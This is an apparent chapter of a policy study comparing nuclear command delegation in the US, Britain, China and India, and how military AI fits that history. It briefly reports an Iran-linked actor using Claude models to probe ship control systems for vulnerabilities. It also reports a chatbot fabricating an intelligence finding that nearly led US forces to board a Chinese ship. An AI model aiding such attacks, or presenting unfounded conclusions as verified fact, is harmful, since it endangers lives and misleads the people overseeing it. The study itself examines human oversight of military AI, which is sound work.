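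Feaver and Geers found three similarities between nuclear and cyber attacks. Both can come very fast, both can come as a surprise, and both involve technical matters that most politicians don't understand. Cyber attacks can be even faster than nuclear ones. A nuclear commander would probably have had some minutes to think, but malicious code can do its damage before anyone has collected the evidence. Feaver and Geers therefore suggested that the counterpart of nuclear predelegation might be an automated authority to respond, and that some automation was inevitable.

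Two differences between nuclear and cyber attacks made them cautious. A ballistic missile can be traced to its launch site, whereas investigators may never establish who sent a piece of malware. And cyber attacks, so far, do not threaten a country's existence, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of giving up control. They concluded that any authority granted in advance would probably cover defence, such as isolating malicious code or discarding hostile traffic, which can be done without knowing who is behind an attack. A serious counterattack would require that knowledge, and they thought it would also take so much human planning that there would be little need for advance permission.

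Feaver and Geers's point about human planning has held up poorly. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, mentions that an actor linked to Iran directed Anthropic's Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in ships' satellite terminals and control systems. Feaver and Geers expected that kind of work to slow an attacker down. Their other point, about not knowing whom to hit, still stands.

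The chapter offers less support for carry-over than its subject suggests. In its argument, the features that carry over from nuclear weapons to computers are time pressure and the difficulty of consulting leaders. Trust in the officers appears mainly as a risk that leaders would have to accept. On this reasoning, the number of seconds a defender has would predict automation, and a country's nuclear posture would add little to the prediction.

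### The 2022 pledge and American law

Britain, France and the United States jointly promised in 2022, at a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep human control over every critical step in a nuclear decision. They described this as long-standing policy. The American government repeated the commitment that October in its own review of nuclear policy.

American law goes less far. The defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires deliberate human action, but it set no penalty or enforcement procedure. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence act that would flatly prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. But according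 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. The draft would therefore leave much of the planning behind a launch decision open to AI.

The main rule for conventional weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the Pentagon has never clearly defined. The directive allows weapons that choose their own targets, but it makes many of them pass a review by senior officials. It exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against objects such as incoming missiles.

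The Senate committee's draft would require the review by law and specify in more detail what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. In the same draft, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts. That year, the Pentagon had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

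### Warning systems

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes plans to add AI to the American early-warning system, in which human operators still interpret what the computers report. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor.

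Most of these uses would reduce false alarms, which have been the main danger in the past. But they would also put software between the sensor and the operator, so if a program discards a track as false, the operator may never get the chance to disagree.

So far the changes are slow. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They do see progress in some areas, including the cybersecurity of the nuclear command system, the sort of defensive job that Feaver and Geers expected to go to machines first.

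Britain's position is harder to judge, partly because the country relies on American equipment. The early-warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire belongs to the American network, so British leaders may depend on software that their government did not choose.

### Ship defences, missiles and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Both navies use the automatic Phalanx gun. On land, the American Patriot system can also fire at incoming missiles by itself. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The operators trusted the classification, and the battery shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members.

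One British weapon moved in the other direction, towards more human control. The original Brimstone missile used radar to find armoured vehicles after an aircraft had launched it. The Royal Air Force had been trusted with nuclear bombs, but it wanted its crews to pick the target themselves when they used this much smaller weapon in Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians were often close together. It therefore asked for a version that also had laser guidance.

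The United States is reorganising its forces around uncrewed weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for an "AI-first" military. In June the president told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026).

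Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

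The name suggests more machine delegation than the memo does. The mission statement is about building uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that a cheap drone should destroy something expensive. A remotely piloted drone would serve that purpose as well as one that picks its own targets, at least until the enemy jams the radio link or there are more drones than pilots.

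The plan also fits Sagan's account of what officers want, because it would give them more to command. It would bring the drone fleet a four-star headquarters, powers like those of a separate service, and new career fields for robotics specialists.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI error in an intelligence report had almost led the American military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year, during the war with Iran. According to Schuler's summary of CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced a finding that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within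 the military.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The story relies on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, did not immediately comment. If the account is accurate, no machine made a lethal decision. People wrote the question, passed on the report and sent up the aircraft, so humans were in the loop throughout, as the term is usually used.

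Yet for some time all of them acted on the chatbot's mistake. The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. Officers take the familiar layout of an intelligence report as a sign that somebody has checked the sources, but here the software produced the layout without checking them. CNN also found that different parts of the military use different AI systems and have no common standard for verifying the output.

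*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) treats the episode as a textbook case of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies war games at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their information came from, but that AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the sources. Her description seems fairer than automation bias alone, since it allows that a careless analyst could have made the same mistake with a search engine.

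Officials had time to catch the error because boarding a ship takes hours, whereas a president facing a missile warning would have minutes. The warning system has a protection that the analyst lacked, because it checks one kind of sensor against another, and a chatbot's mistake could not easily produce false readings from both. A false report is more likely to do damage earlier in a crisis, by convincing leaders that an enemy is preparing to attack. They would then interpret an ambiguous radar signal with that belief in mind.

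In a worse case, nobody caught the error in time. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Keating writes that outdated data in the targeting system was the likely cause, and that the role of Maven, Palantir's command software, is still in question. Maven helped the military strike 1,000 targets that day. At that pace, a person who approves each target has very little time to check whether a building has become a school.

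### Has trust in officers meant trust in machines?

Britain and the United States have both trusted officers with nuclear weapons, and both have promised to keep machines from deciding on their use. The history suggests that this trust helps explain the promise. The main job for an automatic trigger is to retaliate when the leaders are dead, and both countries had already given that job to submarine commanders and generals. The worked example predicts this restraint for a state with reliable officers. But the vulnerability hypothesis predicts it too, because both countries have submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so these two cases can't show which explanation is right.

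The United States is adding AI to nuclear warning slowly, and people still interpret the results. It has moved much faster in conventional intelligence and targeting, without the safeguards that made delegation to officers tolerable. For example, the armed forces vet submarine crews for years, but they let an analyst circulate a chatbot's guess as finished intelligence.

Both countries let machines fire in conventional war, as the hypothesis predicts, but the American timing does not fit. When the Phalanx gun entered service in 1980, the United States had been fitting locks to its nuclear weapons for nearly two decades and had reportedly planned to withdraw its generals' advance permission to use them. It was therefore delegating more to machines while delegating less to officers. Britain bought the same gun without changing its nuclear posture. The speed of incoming missiles is enough to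 explain both purchases, which favours the separation hypothesis.

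## China: party control and a force on higher alert

China has kept usable nuclear weapons from its officers in peacetime since its first test in 1964, whereas Britain and the United States trusted officers with them for decades. It stores most warheads apart from the missiles and reserves the launch order for the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body, chaired by Xi Jinping, that commands the armed forces. It is now preparing more of its weapons for quick use while dismissing many of the generals in charge of them. The substitution hypothesis predicts that rulers will replace officers they distrust with machines, and China is a good place to look for this.

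### A small force that could wait

China's early leaders thought a few weapons would be enough. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and a year later Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), China stopped building in the 1980s once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It could do almost nothing to the United States, which was then close to being an ally.

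Such a force does not need to fire quickly as long as some of it survives. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that no attacker could destroy every launcher in the tunnels under China's mountains. Most warheads can therefore stay in regional stores and a central one in the Qinling mountains. In a crisis, special units would take them to the missile brigades by rail or road.

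Analysts describe six stages between everyday readiness and a launch. Three levels of preparation follow the standing alert, in which bases tighten security and ready their missiles. At the highest of these levels, certain base commanders receive authority to launch, but they can use it only when the Commission sends a formal order. The last two stages are a preparatory order, which gives the units their timing, and the launch order. A Chinese commander who received no order would therefore have no authority to fire, unlike the American generals who had predelegated authority in case no order could reach them.

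Arceneaux adds that several steps in a launch need two authorised officers, and that the launch aborts automatically if any step fails verification. So China has long let equipment override its officers, but only to stop a launch.

Arceneaux classifies this posture as assertive control and attributes it to the military's low organisational autonomy, after ruling out a stronger neighbour and a threat to the regime as explanations. The Soviet Union was China's most dangerous neighbour, but China often had more than twice as many troops in the area, and Soviet supply lines were too poor for a deep invasion. Party leaders dominate decisions about war, including decisions about nuclear weapons.

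That reasoning dates from 2019, before the present build-up and most of the purges. If the purges mean that Xi now fears the generals, China belongs instead on the tree's branch for threatened regimes without a stronger neighbour. That branch also ends in assertive control, so the tree predicts that China will keep releasing its weapons late whether or not Xi is secure at home. The new forces test this prediction.

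### Silos, submarines and satellites

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030, although it found that production slowed in 2025. Past American forecasts give some reason for doubt. In 1984 American military intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, yet the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the current figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos that may not all have missiles yet.

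Since 2020 China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields, and it is adding 30 for older liquid-fuel missiles. Solid-fuel missiles can launch quickly because crews do not have to fuel them first. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the new silos hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of loading on that scale, though they may have missed it. Nobody outside China knows whether the missiles in the silos carry warheads in peacetime.

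China's old practice of storing warheads apart from missiles is hardest to keep up at sea, since a submarine on patrol cannot collect its warheads from shore. American officials have privately suggested that Chinese submarines may now carry armed missiles. Partly for this reason, Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34 Chinese warheads were on missiles in January 2026, up from perhaps 24 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025). Both numbers are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, some Chinese crews may already have use capability in peacetime, unless Beijing withholds a code. That would be a small exception to assertive control that Arceneaux's theory does not predict.

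China is also learning to launch on warning, which its military calls an "early warning counterstrike". It probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and its missile forces practise responding to a detected attack. In a 2021 exercise, a battalion commander learned that an enemy missile would hit the unit in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. Press reports did not say whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force colonel, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed.

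Kristensen and colleagues are not convinced that the policy has changed. Faster forces would also let China disperse its missiles in a crisis and still wait for the first explosion before retaliating. In a November 2025 white paper, China repeated that it will never use nuclear weapons first. In April 2026 it told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it keeps its forces at a "moderate" level of alert and raises that level only on the Commission's order.

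Launching on warning would suit a party that distrusts its officers better than American-style predelegation would. A leader who can fire while incoming missiles are still in the air would not need to authorise a general to fire after they land. But the leader would have to decide within minutes, relying on sensors and the software that interprets them. Warheads would also have to be mounted on the missiles, within reach of the crews, so locks and codes would matter more than they did when the warheads were stored in a mountain.

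Zhang attributes the build-up mainly to fear that American weapons could destroy most of China's missiles and that missile defences could stop the rest. Under the vulnerability hypothesis, a government with this fear should turn to automation. China has instead invested mostly in more missiles, more hiding places and earlier warning. Su and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had directly linked AI to China's efforts to launch on warning.

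### The purges

In July 2023 the party removed the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles, and replaced them with officers from the navy and the air force. It dismissed the defence minister, Li Shangfu, that October. In November 2024 it suspended Miao Hua, who ran the Commission's political department. By early 2025 one of the Commission's two vice-chairmen, He Weidong, had stopped appearing at important meetings. The Pentagon's list of removed generals and admirals includes some whose removal was not previously public (Erickson 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*).

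American official sources differ on the reason for the purges. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon report that Erickson summarises, blames corruption. *Chapter 2 U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, instead describes purges of leaders the party sees as insufficiently loyal. Both could be true, since corruption charges are a convenient way to remove rivals.

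The reason matters for what the party will do with machines. If Xi doubts the generals' loyalty, a machine that carries out orders and has no ambitions is attractive. If the trouble is corruption, the machines are suspect too, because the corruption was in buying and building equipment. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that some of the new silos had lids that would not open properly for a launch. In the following months, satellites photographed covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably while workers repaired the lids. A leader whose procurement system delivered faulty lids has little reason to trust it to deliver sound launch software. Faults in warning software are also harder to find than faulty lids, and might not appear until a real attack or a false alarm.

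Kristensen and colleagues suggest that the dismissals may make the leadership less willing to put warheads on missiles in peacetime. Estimates of deployed warheads rose while the dismissals continued, which is weak evidence against this.

### Obedient machines and party decisions

The party's distrust of commanders could lead it to welcome machines because they obey orders, or to refuse any decision it does not make itself. It could do both if the machines only carried out orders. In its April 2026 statement to the treaty conference, China praised its command system for "the strictest and most accurate execution of orders", a standard that suits machines at least as well as officers.

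Chinese military writers call the war they are preparing for "intelligentised", meaning that AI is used throughout intelligence, command and weapons. Under the armed forces' core operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, China wants to link its sensors and forces in one network under a centralised command, according to the Department of War. AI would sort the data quickly so that commanders could find and strike weak points in the American system. China is also trying to add AI to the war games its staffs use to compare plans. This use of AI strengthens central command, as one would expect from a party that distrusts its field commanders. But distrust can't be the only reason to want such a network, because the United States uses AI for much the same work and gives its officers more freedom.

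Chinese scholars are more wary of AI in nuclear command. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a specialist in internet governance from Shanghai, who warns that nobody may be able to tell why an AI system in a nuclear control centre reached its conclusion, and that operators would doubt it in an emergency. Others worry that AI could make it harder to say who is accountable, or could help the United States find China's mobile launchers. That last worry could push China towards more AI, because a government that expects a faster enemy wants faster warning. Su and colleagues also describe the fear of a false negative, an attack that the warning system misses, as a reason to automate. This fear is strongest in a country that isn't sure how much of its force would survive a first strike.

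The evidence from weapons is thinner. The Department of War reports that China has studied how well autonomous systems have worked in Ukraine and is adapting its forces and training. Two Chinese companies flew prototypes of a new combat aircraft in December 2024, and the finished aircraft may direct uncrewed ones. Su and colleagues mention an alleged project called the Underwater Great Wall, whose uncrewed vessels would wait at narrow passages to draw an enemy's fire, reveal its position or ram it. None of these reports shows how far the machines would choose targets by themselves.

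If distrust drives the party's choices, it should prefer drones that take orders from a command post, because it can't control a drone that hunts alone after losing its radio link, much as it can't control a distant general. If China bought large numbers of drones that hunt alone, the motive would more likely be enemy jamming, as in Russia's case.

China's formal position allows both. In 2018 it supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but only on those that met several conditions, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A drone with a working off switch would therefore not be covered.

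### What Washington and Beijing have said

China made its clearest commitment on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Xi met President Biden in Lima. Each government published its own account of the meeting. According to both, the presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. Neither account defined human control or provided a way to verify it. Scharre and Depp call the agreement "a valuable first step".

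Two years later the commitments sounded broader, but less was put in writing. At the White House in September 2026, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while President Trump resisted curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety.

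Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a narrower version from the same interview, in which AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Bessent did not say what counts as major, though a gun that shoots down incoming missiles presumably does not.

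Voice of America reported that month that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December 2026 that China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control", a phrase about AI in general.

| Meeting | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in each government's own account |
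| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI safety | Announced by the United States |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Spoken, by Bessent on television |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI in general stays under human control | China's account of the talks |

The spoken agreement would restrict China far more than the written one, if it exists in the form Bessent described. Xi may have agreed to something vaguer, or Beijing may not want to be held to what Bessent described. Until China publishes a similar commitment, the Lima wording is the safer guide to its policy.

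The Lima promise is consistent with the party's refusal to give up decisions, but the party conceded little by making it, because China had never let anyone outside the top leadership decide on nuclear use. The promise also does not cover early warning, where China is expanding its capabilities.

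## India: civilian control and dispersed weapons

Like China, India has kept its nuclear weapons disassembled in peacetime, away from the officers who would fire them. But India's leaders are elected, and its soldiers have never tried to overthrow them. By Feaver's reasoning, its leaders could safely let the soldiers hold the weapons.

### From the prime minister to the launcher

Only the prime minister can order India's forces to prepare or use nuclear weapons, according to Arceneaux. The national security adviser helps the prime minister decide and makes sure others carry out the order. If the prime minister dies, a designated successor can give the order.

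The government describes a slightly more collective arrangement. Its statement of January 2003, as summarised in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), gave the power to authorise nuclear use to a Political Council chaired by the prime minister. A second council, under the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its decisions. Together they form the Nuclear Command Authority. It is unclear whether the Political Council would have to meet before a launch. The cabinet's security committee also approved alternative chains of command for retaliation, but the statement did not describe them.

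In the same statement, the government promised never to use nuclear weapons first and to answer a nuclear attack with massive retaliation. It kept the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack.

In a crisis, the custodians of an Indian nuclear weapon arm it, disperse it, join it to a missile or aircraft, and finally release it to military control. The prime minister's office has to approve each of these four steps, and nobody may carry one out alone. Officers therefore gain control only at the last step, whereas British officers have it before any crisis begins.

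Different organisations also held the parts. At least until the mid-2000s, the Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores, and the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the state's weapons laboratories, held the triggers and detonators. The armed forces had the missiles and aircraft but no direct access to any part of a bomb, so a general would have needed the help of two civilian agencies to get a usable weapon. The analyst Ashley Tellis called this arrangement a "super-PAL".

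India probably has coded locks as well. Several former government officials and advisers told Arceneaux that technical controls existed, though the details are secret. Crews of every type of nuclear weapon appear to need a code at the last stage, and the codes are held centrally so that a commander can't bypass the chain of command.

The military's Strategic Forces Command operates the missiles and aircraft under the civilian-led authority. Its chain of command is separate from the one for conventional war. The army, navy and air force take turns leading it, so no service can dominate nuclear policy. Many of its commanders go on to other posts, and an officer who defied the politicians would risk their career. The command needs permission from the prime minister's office even to coordinate with civilian bodies on nuclear matters. The three service chiefs can advise the Political Council in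 a crisis if asked, but they don't meet it regularly.

### Why a secure democracy keeps its officers out

India reaches the last question in Arceneaux's decision tree because the first two don't apply. China defeated India in a 1962 border war and still disputes the frontier, but an invader would have to cross the mountains, and the Indian officials Arceneaux interviewed considered the conventional threat modest. Pakistan is weaker than India on land, at sea and in the air. It has supported militant attacks on India while protected by its own nuclear weapons, and India has responded with conventional military plans. In the best known, Cold Start, the army would quickly seize a little territory and trade it for concessions. Caste conflicts and separatist movements have troubled India but have not threatened its political order.

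The remaining factor, military organisational autonomy, is low. Soon after independence in 1947, India's leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief and put a civilian ministry between themselves and the generals. For decades they refused to appoint a chief of defence staff, a single officer to coordinate the services and advise the prime minister, although official reviews recommended it. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the post in 2019, with civilian oversight of its role in both conventional and nuclear matters.

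Politicians and scientists built the bomb in the same way. Until the early 1990s the air force had only a marginal role, although its pilots would have had to drop the weapon. Verghese Koithara, a retired vice admiral, writes that this sidelining of the military "has no parallel in global nuclear weapons development history".

This contradicts Feaver's expectation that stable states delegate, and Arceneaux counts it as a clear failure of the theory. But Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, said in one of the interviews that civilians had kept the weapons from the military largely because access would have given it an unacceptable means of challenging them. If so, Indian politicians distrusted their officers even though the officers were obedient, and India would fit Feaver's basic idea that leaders withhold weapons from soldiers they fear. The mistake would be to judge that fear by whether the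 soldiers had ever rebelled.

Prakash's account also poses a problem for Arceneaux, whose tree classifies India's regime as secure and attributes the posture to a habit of excluding officers. If politicians formed that habit because they feared a coup, it reflects a mild version of the domestic threat that the tree had already ruled out. The tree predicts an assertive posture either way, so India's case can't show which step explains the posture.

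### Canisters and submarines

New weapons are undermining the physical part of this system. India now seals some of its land-based missiles in canisters, climate-controlled tubes that also serve as launchers. The manufacturer often fits the warhead before sealing the tube. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expects canisters to shorten the time needed to put the new Agni-P missile on alert in a crisis.

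By 2018, Narang had already concluded that India might no longer keep its nuclear force disassembled. *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea*, in India's World, recalls that DRDO advertised the larger Agni-V as ready for launch "from anywhere at anytime", and that in a video of a 2015 test the seal stayed intact until launch. Narang was inferring from advertising and a test, though, and a missile designed to carry its warhead in the tube can still hold a dummy in peacetime.

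As in China's case, keeping warheads separate from missiles is hardest at sea. In November 2018, India announced the first patrol of its missile submarine Arihant without saying what was aboard, and a former admiral told an Indian news site that the submarine's missiles had nuclear warheads. India has launched four such submarines, and three are probably operational.

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that India has about 190 warheads and "may have started" to deploy a few on one submarine that patrols occasionally. The yearbook counts 12 Indian warheads as deployed, the first time it has counted any. The estimate is cautious because it rests on the canisters and the patrols, and nobody outside the government has seen a warhead aboard. The defence ministry has not confirmed it, and according to IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment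 of 12 Nuclear Warheads*, the government has not acknowledged any change of doctrine.

The political scientist Kunal Singh has argued that India has good reason to arm its missile submarines in peacetime. If they stay unarmed, India loses much of the benefit of building them. Loading the warheads during a crisis would be difficult, might look like a step towards war, and could tempt an enemy to strike before the submarines leave port.

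China is the main reason for the build-up. Kristensen and Korda write that India has spent the past decade investing in longer-range weapons that seem to be aimed at China, though Pakistan remains a major factor in its planning. South Asian Voices (2026), a website on the region's security, writes that a readier force would also help India in a test of resolve with Pakistan. So far India's submarines are poorly suited to targeting China. Arihant's missiles reach only about 700 kilometres. A newer type reaches 3,500 kilometres but needs more tests, and even with it a submarine could hit Beijing only from a small area in the northern Bay of Bengal.

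This is also a problem for Arceneaux's theory, because the pressure on India's posture has not come from any of the factors in the tree's three questions. The mountains have not changed, the regime is secure, and the generals are no more influential than before. India seems to be changing its posture because it worries about whether its arsenal could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Arceneaux found that this worry was a poor explanation of India's posture during its first two decades as a nuclear power.

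### Is control still assertive?

Once an armed submarine sails, its weapons are dispersed and joined to their missiles, and sailors have possession of them. India's leaders will therefore have given, before any crisis starts, most of the approvals they once would have given in steps during one. The crew no longer needs two civilian agencies to act before it has a usable weapon, so political control depends on the code.

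Arceneaux expects the codes and procedures to be enough to preserve civilian control, and so did the people he interviewed in 2019. Balraj Nagal, who led the Strategic Forces Command from 2008 to 2010, described the canisters as a "natural evolution" that merely improves the arsenal. Arvind Gupta, a former deputy national security adviser, said strict civilian oversight remained a guiding principle. Both men had helped run the system they were defending, and neither could know how a later government would equip its submarines.

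Narang suspects that Indian submarine crews may be able to launch as soon as they put to sea. The suspicion is plausible partly because the submarines are meant to retaliate after an attack has destroyed much else, possibly including the means of sending them a code. If the crew has no code on board and none arrives, the submarine cannot launch when India needs it most. The government can build communications that would survive an attack, or it can put the code aboard under seal, which would make its posture at sea much like Britain's.

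CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, objects that press reports confuse a submarine's normal operation with high alert, in which weapons are ready for immediate use. The distinction is fair, because control remains assertive in the sense that matters here if a submarine carries warheads that nobody aboard can fire. But the objection does not establish that India's submarines work this way, and Kristensen and Korda think India may have occasionally put warheads on high alert.

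For now, assertive control better describes the force as a whole, since SIPRI estimates that 178 of the 190 warheads are in storage. Whether it also describes the submarine depends on where the code is kept, which India is unlikely to reveal. India's World forecasts that the fleet will grow to six or eight boats. If crews can launch without a code from shore, each new boat will put more of the force outside assertive control, and the tree's prediction for India will look worse.

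### Machines in nuclear command

Nothing public suggests that India lets a machine take part in a launch decision. The prime minister's office approves every step of the procedure and at least two people carry it out, which leaves little room for a machine. As in China, the equipment that overrides India's officers works only to prevent a launch.

India has been reluctant to turn this into a commitment. Saalman surveyed official documents up to early 2026 and found no public commitment on AI in nuclear command. Saalman also reports that Indian envoys interviewed in 2018 refused to discuss the subject. Some retired officers have discussed it publicly. One of them, Prakash Menon, urged the government in 2023 to declare that AI would not launch nuclear weapons by itself. India abstained in the UN vote on the question but has since spoken in favor of human control.

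India's reticence is weak evidence of a hidden plan, because it says little about its nuclear forces in general. Its doctrine is more informative. A government that intends to absorb a first strike and then retaliate doesn't need software that can launch before the enemy's missiles land. It does need to survive a decapitation strike, and India has prepared for one with a designated successor, alternative chains of command and submarines. Under the vulnerability hypothesis, a growing Chinese arsenal should make automatic launch more attractive, but so far it has led India to hide warheads at sea.

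The evidence on warning and planning is thinner. In 2018 a defence ministry task force listed nuclear warfare among the fields in which AI might be useful, but gave no details. A long ministry report from July 2022 on AI in defence covers topics from surveillance to supply chains but does not contain the word "nuclear".

Most of the AI uses Saalman could trace relate to the nuclear forces but are not part of their command. DRDO uses AI in making missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni series, to predict how a design will perform and to find flaws. The navy is thought to be adding it to systems that monitor engines and damage aboard its next warships, including nuclear-powered ones. This software does not make decisions about an attack, so it does not count as machine delegation.

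The Rafale fighter, which SIPRI lists among India's nuclear-capable aircraft, came from France with a Thales processor that analyses reconnaissance images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Faster image analysis could eventually influence what pilots and planners treat as a target. If it did, India would have acquired some automation with the aircraft, without its government choosing a policy on it. Saalman notes, however, that the degree of AI is unclear even in India's older nuclear-capable aircraft.

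### Drones and the fighting of May 2025

India has been much less guarded about AI in conventional war. Its officials present military AI mainly as a way to watch borders and catch infiltrators, smugglers and terrorists. Saalman's survey includes Ghatak, an armed drone under development; Indrajaal, a system for stopping hostile drones; software for coordinating groups of robots; and underwater vehicles for surveillance, decoy work and attack. These projects show what India wants to build, but give little idea of which decisions it would leave to machines.

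The fighting with Pakistan in May 2025 is an example of weapons in use. In April, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and began air and missile strikes on 7 May. The two countries fought for about 88 hours in their most serious clash in decades.

India and Pakistan both sent drones in large numbers. On 8 May Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops, Israeli-made loitering munitions. India's government later said loitering munitions had destroyed Pakistani radars and missile systems. On 9 May an Indian military spokeswoman said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones against 36 places overnight, apparently to test the air defences and gather intelligence. She added that the first wreckage suggested they were Songars, small armed drones made in Turkey. These figures come from governments at war,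 which had reasons to exaggerate what they had shot down.

The two weapons differ in what they can do without a person. An operator normally flies the Songar by video link and decides when it fires. The Harop can attack with the human out of the loop, by homing in on a radar's signals, or with the human in the loop, when an operator chooses the target through its camera.

The wreckage of a Harop doesn't show whether its crew chose the target or let the weapon attack on its own. A radar destroyed while transmitting could have been hit either way. To know how much India delegated, an outsider would need the crews' orders or the recorded video. The same is true of the defenders, whose gun crews might have switched to automatic fire when facing several hundred drones in one night. The fighting in May 2025 shows that both armies own and use weapons with some ability to attack alone, but not that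 a machine chose any particular target.

Kristensen and Korda write that India struck Pakistani air and missile bases believed to have nuclear missions, although both sides took deliberate steps to avoid a nuclear crisis. A munition that homes in on radar signals can't distinguish a radar that protects an ordinary airfield from one that protects an airfield where nuclear weapons might arrive the next day. Pakistani officers might not know whether India had intended to disable their radars. So even if a government leaves every nuclear decision to humans, its autonomous conventional weapons can push the other side towards a nuclear decision.

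### What India would allow

On 16 May 2025, six days after the ceasefire, India submitted a paper to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. India called human judgement and oversight "essential", but it defined a fully autonomous weapon narrowly, as one that carries out all three steps of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human involvement. It wanted any rules to exclude uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop.

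On a plain reading, India's definition would exempt a Harop whose operator can call off the attack and a gun that fires automatically while its crew watches. It might cover a munition that searches and strikes with nobody able to intervene. China's definition is similar and would also exempt a machine that somebody can stop. Neither country has endorsed the declarations of the international summits on responsible military AI, which include a call for human control over nuclear use.

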